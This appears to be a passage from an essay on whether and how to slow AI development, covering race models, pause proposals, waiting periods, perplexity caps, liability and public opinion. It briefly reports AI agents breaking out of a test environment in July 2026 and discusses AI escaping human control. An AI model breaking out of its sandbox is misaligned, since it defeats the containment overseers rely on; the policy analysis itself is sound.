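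The EA Forum's entry on the *Long reflection* describes a related difficulty. People would have to make themselves safe before reflecting, but that might require a world government or other arrangements that settle the questions they meant to leave open. Ord has suggested keeping binding international rules to the minimum needed to prevent catastrophe. This would reduce the problem, but it would also leave countries free to make many of the irreversible changes Hanson describes.

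*The Long (Self-)Correction* gives a different reason to wait. It argues that people are currently too flawed to build very powerful technology at all, because they have no workable moral theory, plan badly over long periods, and overrate their own competence. This description is hard to dispute, but someone with the same flaws would have to decide when people had improved enough.

Actual proposals are for much shorter delays. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) interviewed Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team at the AI Futures Project proposes roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. That might be enough time to agree on who commands an army of robots, though it wouldn't settle moral philosophy.

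People could also keep their options open by putting an expiry date on big decisions. Thomas Jefferson thought every law should lapse after 19 years, arguing that the earth belongs to the living. Governments set up Intelsat, the first global communications satellite network, under temporary agreements that they replaced about nine years later. Forethought reports that the temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Fast change complicates the idea, because a 20-year law might outlast several revolutions in technology. MacAskill suggests that such a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation. Either kind of limit works only if whoever holds power at the time is willing to honor it.

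### Safer but worse

A faster transition could raise the chance of survival and still lower the expected value of the future. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the best feasible future is worth 100, a free but mediocre society is worth 50, a permanent dictatorship is worth 5 and extinction is worth 0.

| | Slower transition | Faster transition |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that humanity survives | 80% | 85% |
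| Chance of permanent dictatorship, given survival | 20% | 35% |
| Average value, given survival | 41 | 34.25 |
| Expected value of the future | 32.8 | 29.1 |

Going faster removes a quarter of the extinction risk but makes the future about 11 per cent less valuable. The faster and slower paths would be equally good if speed raised the chance of dictatorship from 20 per cent to only about 25 per cent. In the terms of the earlier formula, dp/ds is positive, but the fall in V(G) outweighs it.

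If dictatorship were less bad, with a value of 40, the faster path would instead score higher, at 39.5 to 38.4. The result also depends on what follows extinction. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, another species would probably rebuild civilisation eventually, and that aliens might settle this part of the universe even if nothing on Earth survived. If the future after human extinction were worth 20 for that reason, survival would matter less, and the faster path would trail by 4.7 points instead of 3.7.

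In *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026) says MacAskill's series dramatically changed their view of what is most worth doing. The writer now works for Forethought, so this isn't independent support. Someone can accept the whole argument for caring about the quality of the future and still favour speed. Suppose slowing down required a world authority that nobody could remove from power, giving the slower path the 35 per cent chance of dictatorship and the faster one the 20 per cent. The faster path would then be worth 34.9 and the slower one 27.4.

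## What would proposals to slow AI change while developers are competing?

A developer with no rivals could slow down and spend the extra time on testing, but one in a race may skip tests to stay ahead. Competition can therefore make AI arrive sooner and also make it more dangerous when it arrives. A proposal to slow AI may do little for safety if developers still compete as fiercely as before. Easing the competition could help even if the arrival date barely changed.

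### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that each want to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and µ. It chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

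A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If all n teams choose the same s, each has a 1/n chance of winning. A team that trims its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and beating a rival is worth s × e to it. But it might have won anyway, with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. Teams stop trimming when the gain and the loss are equal:

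s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If the formula gives 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety. The table shows the chance of disaster when µ is 1, using Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for different levels of knowledge.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
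| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them raises the danger throughout the table. But adding teams can lower the danger if winning depends much more on skill than on corner-cutting and each team knows only its own capability. In that case, the winner is likely to be a very capable team that had no need to take risks.

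Knowing where rivals stand is dangerous in the model because a team that knows it is behind has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to respond. When all teams know each other's positions, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader with a bigger lead is safer until it reaches that maximum.

This complicates current proposals to slow AI, many of which would have companies reveal more about their progress. Anthropic told METR that it had redacted information from METR's October assessment because the information could accelerate other developers. But secrecy also makes it harder for rivals to trust each other. In the model, when enmity is 0.5, full disclosure is safer than each team knowing only its own position, so openness may work best among rivals who could accept each other's success.

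### The same date with different dangers

The race in *Racing to the Precipice* has a winner but no dates. A budget adds them. Suppose each firm divides its money between speed and safety. Its chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed, and the chance that its AI is safe equals the share of its budget that it spends on safety. A firm profits only if it wins with a safe AI. If n equal firms each choose their best split, the share they spend on speed is

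(n − 1) / (2n − 1)

Two firms spend 33 per cent of their money on speed, and five firms spend 44 per cent. If the industry has $100 billion, splitting it among five firms instead of two makes AI arrive sooner and raises the chance of disaster from 33 to 44 per cent.

If the two firms instead have $133 billion between them, they spend $44 billion on speed, as much as the five firms did, so AI arrives on the same date. But the chance of disaster is still only 33 per cent. We therefore learn little about the danger from AI's arrival date unless we also know whether rivalry or plentiful money produced it.

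The example is crude, since a real firm with more money could buy more safety in absolute terms. It does show why a merger might help, although it would also concentrate power.

### Launching at a loss

Most people would expect a worse potential catastrophe to make competitors more careful. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if the catastrophe hits everyone equally. Two players compete to launch AGI. Launching costs I. With probability π the AI is safe and the leader wins a prize, V. Otherwise both players lose D. In a winner-takes-all race, their expected payoffs are

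leader = πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower = −(1 − π)D

Both lines include the catastrophe, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever V is above I/π, however large D is. But launching is better than nobody launching only if V is above (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

Suppose I = 10, D = 100 and π = 0.5. A player prefers leading to following if the prize is above 20, but launching has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 120. With a prize of 60, the leader expects to lose 30 and the follower expects to lose 50. Both would be better off if nobody launched, yet each would still rather lead than follow. Tan calls the range between 20 and 120 the "suicide region". Raising D to 1,000 moves the top of that range to 1,020.

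Nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike can expect to survive. Its payoff from waiting is about zero, so the harm from a catastrophe no longer cancels out when the country compares striking with waiting, and a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

The result depends on the assumption that if one player holds back, the other launches immediately with the same risk. If one player's restraint gave both players more time, π would rise, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. Tan cites a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which players choose whether to cooperate before the race starts. In that model, restraint can be stable if the expected catastrophe outweighs the advantage of being first.

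Tan also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI stopped some training after its agents broke out of a test environment in July, and Sam Altman called the incident the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the company resumed training within weeks.

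Players who trust themselves more than their rivals have a further reason to hurry. If a player thinks its own AI has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's has 50 per cent, going first lowers the expected damage by 10 when D is 100, and by 100 when D is 1,000. The people most afraid of a catastrophe can therefore be the most eager to launch. Tan gives Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as an example. Amodei rejects this description in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he says his "Race to the Top" means setting an example that other companies copy, not beating them to safe AI. But he also writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which is a reason to go faster.

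### The 2023 pause letter and stored-up computing power

Proposals to slow AI can change the overall pace of development, the pace of one stage, what developers build, or who makes those decisions. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter aimed mainly at the overall pace. Its signatories asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted developers to use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments to impose the pause if companies refused.

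No leading company paused. Elon Musk signed the letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, in July 2023. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he compares studying the dangers of advanced AI on 2023 models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two with today's models could teach researchers enough to reduce the risk greatly.

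A month before the letter, Altman had expressed a different preference in his essay *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He favoured short timelines with a slow takeoff, in which AGI arrives early but takes a long time to become far more capable than people. He argued that an early start would make coordination easier and leave less computing power unused. Bostrom's case for a short, late pause also favours moving quickly at first and slowing down later, but it relies on researchers stopping at the end.

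This stock of unused computing power is called a compute overhang. If the world's computing power doubles every year during a two-year pause in training, developers could train their next model with four times as much computing power as before the pause. They would skip the intermediate models, which might have revealed problems while those problems were still small. Much of the delay would also disappear as soon as the pause ended.

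This is a good argument against ending a pause suddenly, but regulators could let developers use the accumulated chips gradually. If the largest training run were allowed to double in size every six months while the chip supply doubled every year, developers would take two years to catch up and would pass through the intermediate sizes on the way. A long pause might also leave a smaller overhang by discouraging investors from paying for new chips.

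The overhang argument also gives people a reason to build fewer chips. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on American data centres over four years. OpenAI could argue that no chips will pile up because it will use them as they arrive, but the added computing power would then speed up the later stage that Altman wanted to be slow.

### Asking for brakes

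By July 2026 Altman was saying that "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could prepare for new capabilities. That month, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

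The signatories wanted the means to slow AI development if it ever became necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. OpenAI backed them in a company statement, saying AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz argues that without groundwork, governments and companies will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. That seems right, and people who disagree completely about the best speed can still agree to it. The difficulty is that they also have to agree on when to slow down.

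### What would a waiting period do?

Amodei's November essay contains a much more specific plan. He proposes that American law should require the following of companies at or near the frontier, as Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises it:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block a release or even a training run
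- outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's
- a waiting period before a much stronger model helps to build the next one
- capability thresholds that companies may not pass without matching gains in safety and security.

The waiting period would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which people are no longer involved.

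A 90-day wait wouldn't delay the next model by 90 days, because the company could keep using its older model in the meantime. Let w be the length of the wait, and suppose research goes k times as fast with the new model as with the old one. The delay is then

w × (1 − 1/k)

If the new model doubles the speed of research, waiting 90 days to use it sets research back 45 days. If it makes research ten times as fast, the wait sets research back 81 days. The rule is therefore better targeted than a fixed cut in everyone's budget, because it slows research most when AI is speeding it up most. However fast AI became, a company could use at most about four much stronger models a year to build their successors.

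A company could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in steps too small for any new model to count as "significantly" more capable. An agency could respond by measuring the combined improvement, but it would need to know what the company was doing, which is one reason Amodei wants evaluators inside AI companies.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. If a new model doubles the speed of research, the wait sets research back by one week. The company can use the model for safety and security work during that time, so the rule also slightly changes the order of the work.

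Anthropic took other steps that may matter more. It delayed training its next model from November until at least January, used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, and said it would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff into alignment, security and safeguards, and has paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. These steps change what the company works on as well as how fast it works. Amodei describes them as experiments, not permanent commitments.

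| Proposal | What it would mainly alter |
|---|---|
| 2023 pause letter | Total pace |
| Altman's short timelines with a slow takeoff | Pace at different stages: faster before AGI, slower after it |
| July 2026 letter | Who is able to slow AI later |
| Amodei's waiting period | Pace at the stage where AI improves AI |
| Amodei's capability thresholds | What companies may build, and in what order |
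| Amodei's testing rules and evaluators | Who decides, and what they know |

### What should a limit measure?

Governments have often used computing power to decide which models to regulate, because it is easy to measure. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, applies to models whose training takes more than 10^26 operations. But Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms have been the main source of recent gains in what models can do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he says that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations.

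A fixed cap on computing power gets looser as training becomes more efficient. If researchers triple the efficiency of training each year, after two years a developer under the cap could train a model that would have needed nine times as much computing power when the cap was set. To hold capabilities steady, regulators would have to cut the cap by two thirds every year and know how fast developers' secret algorithms were improving.

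Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to discover better algorithms. Limiting all the computing power a company uses for experiments would therefore slow progress more than limiting only its largest training run. Such a limit would also be harder to check, and it would restrict safety experiments unless regulators exempted them.

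In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes a limit based on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, which takes better algorithms into account. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure of the next token, or piece of text, as someone choosing between two equally likely ones. Developers would agree on a level and promise not to go beyond it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Because the limit would depend on that milestone rather than a fixed date, slow safety research would automatically lengthen the delay.

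Developers would have to settle the details of a slowdown quickly. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity at OpenAI fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities as log-perplexity falls from 0.70 to 0.68. That drop would have taken 11 months at the old rate, but takes less than seven weeks at the new one. The acceleration also suggests that an early start may not bring the slow takeoff Altman hoped for.

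Perplexity is also a problematic measure because it depends on how a model splits text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens than OpenAI's. Suppose one model divides a passage into 100 tokens with an average log-perplexity of 0.7, and another divides it into 140 tokens with an average of 0.5. Both totals are 70, so the models predict the passage equally well, but the second looks much closer to any limit. Companies could fix this by measuring perplexity per character.

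Kaplan raises the harder problem that perplexity is measured before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A company could therefore stop at the agreed limit and keep making its model more capable through reinforcement learning. Even so, a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks perplexity is a much better guide than computing power alone.

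Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists three other things to track: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Together, these would help outsiders see whether a company was using a slowdown to improve safety, which measures of capability can't show.

### Who gains from slowing down?

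David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December, meaning that companies were asking for rules that would serve their own interests. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, Bolt (2026) reported that Sacks had asked in September why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down.

Slowing down alone is expensive for a developer, and agreeing with rivals to slow down may be illegal because American competition law restricts such agreements. Amodei says that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. The difference between Anthropic's 14 days and the 60 to 90 it recommends for everyone gives a rough idea of how much competition reduces caution. These obstacles only partly answer Sacks's question, which is still fair to ask of any company that could wait longer than it does.

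The charge of capture fits compulsory testing by licensed outsiders better than it fits the waiting period. Testing could favour big companies, which can more easily pay for it. The waiting period would mostly burden whoever is ahead, since only a much stronger model would trigger it. That should reassure smaller rivals, but a rule that slows only the leader could make that company less careful. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions when competitors can see each other's progress.

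Sacks prefers to make companies pay for the harm they cause. Constantin (2026) notes in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that the European Union's strict product liability rules take effect on December 9, 2026. Liability changes which products are worth building, though it doesn't set a pace. It is also one of Tan's two remedies for reckless launches. In the earlier example, a bill of 200 for a failed launch, enough to cover both players' losses, would raise the prize needed to make launching attractive from 20 to 220.

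However, liability suits ordinary accidents much better than catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Anthropic went public in November at a valuation of $1.3 trillion. A global catastrophe could cost far more than that, and after an extinction there would be no courts to collect the money.

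Tan's other remedy is for the winner to share the prize. With the same numbers, the suicide region disappears if the runner-up is guaranteed about 45 per cent of it. Companies might sign such a contract, but it is much harder to imagine the United States and China doing so over military power.

Dave Karpf accepts that commercial competition is dangerous but objects to Amodei proposing the remedy. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he argues that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow. Amodei's plan does give government agencies real power, but his company has chosen the timing of the debate and much of its vocabulary, and a legislature could reasonably start from a different proposal. In November, California officials proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors in laboratories, and Lori Trahan, a member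 of Congress, added the dangers of recursive self-improvement to a bill called the FRONTIER Act.

### China, and the case for stopping

Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. If six more generations of AI remained before the critical stage, and each one waited the full 60 to 90 days, the delay would total 12 to 18 months. That is about the extra year or two that he thinks would greatly reduce the risk, but it is also longer than the American lead. A rule that applied only in the United States could therefore use up that lead before it had provided the extra time, unless export controls also slowed China or its government agreed to similar rules.

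Amodei wants both, along with tighter controls on chips, and he praises the White House for setting up a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The two aims may conflict, since export controls are likely to increase the enmity that makes races dangerous. But a larger lead gives American companies more room for caution. We don't know which effect would be stronger, and it probably depends on whether Chinese leaders see the controls as temporary.

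Competition within the United States may be easier to manage than people thought. In June, Scientific American quoted a sceptic who said that Elon Musk would never slow down, let alone China. By September, Musk had responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. But a favourable response doesn't commit anyone to slowing down, and none of his rivals is yet bound by a waiting period.

People who want AI development to stop consider these proposals far too weak. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) imagines a car travelling at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Amodei's proposal had seemed to him like slowing to 50, when the driver needs to stop. After the November essay, Häggström changed the figure to 85. He calculates that if six generations remain before AI escapes human control, 14 days for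 each would add only 84 days.

Häggström thinks a company on course to destroy the world should stop, regardless of what its competitors do. Supporters call this idea SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". The writer Scott Alexander argued against it in November, and Mowshowitz and Buterin published replies criticising his argument.

Suppose two companies are equally likely to build superintelligence first. The careful one has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe and the careless one has a 30 per cent chance, so the overall risk is 20 per cent. If the careful company stops, the risk rises to 30 per cent. Stopping makes the world safer only if the careless company, no longer facing a competitor, cuts its own risk below 20 per cent, or if the shock of the careful company's exit persuades governments to act.

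Both are possible. If a leading company quit, that would be a much more convincing warning than another essay. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a single team without rivals chooses complete safety when µ and e are both 1, but a leading team would soon have rivals if others were six to twelve months behind. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, so his disagreement with Häggström is partly about whether rivals would follow and partly about how dangerous the technology is.

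### What pace do people want?

AI researchers have been divided over how fast AI should progress. For the 2023 survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Katja Grace and colleagues asked researchers who had published at leading conferences what rate of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35 per cent chose slower progress, including 5 per cent who chose much slower, while 27 per cent chose the current speed and 38 per cent chose faster. Those answers predate most of the acceleration and the incidents of 2026, so they are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

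The public is more cautious, at least in the United States. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, while 9 per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In an October 2025 poll by the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the pause letter, 64 per cent said either that nobody should build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever build it.

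These questions combine speed with direction. Someone could choose Gallup's slower option because they want the rules and don't mind the delay. Grace and colleagues came closer to isolating speed by asking researchers to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. Competing developers can't assume that, and a researcher who preferred slower progress under that assumption might not if only the most careful companies slowed down.
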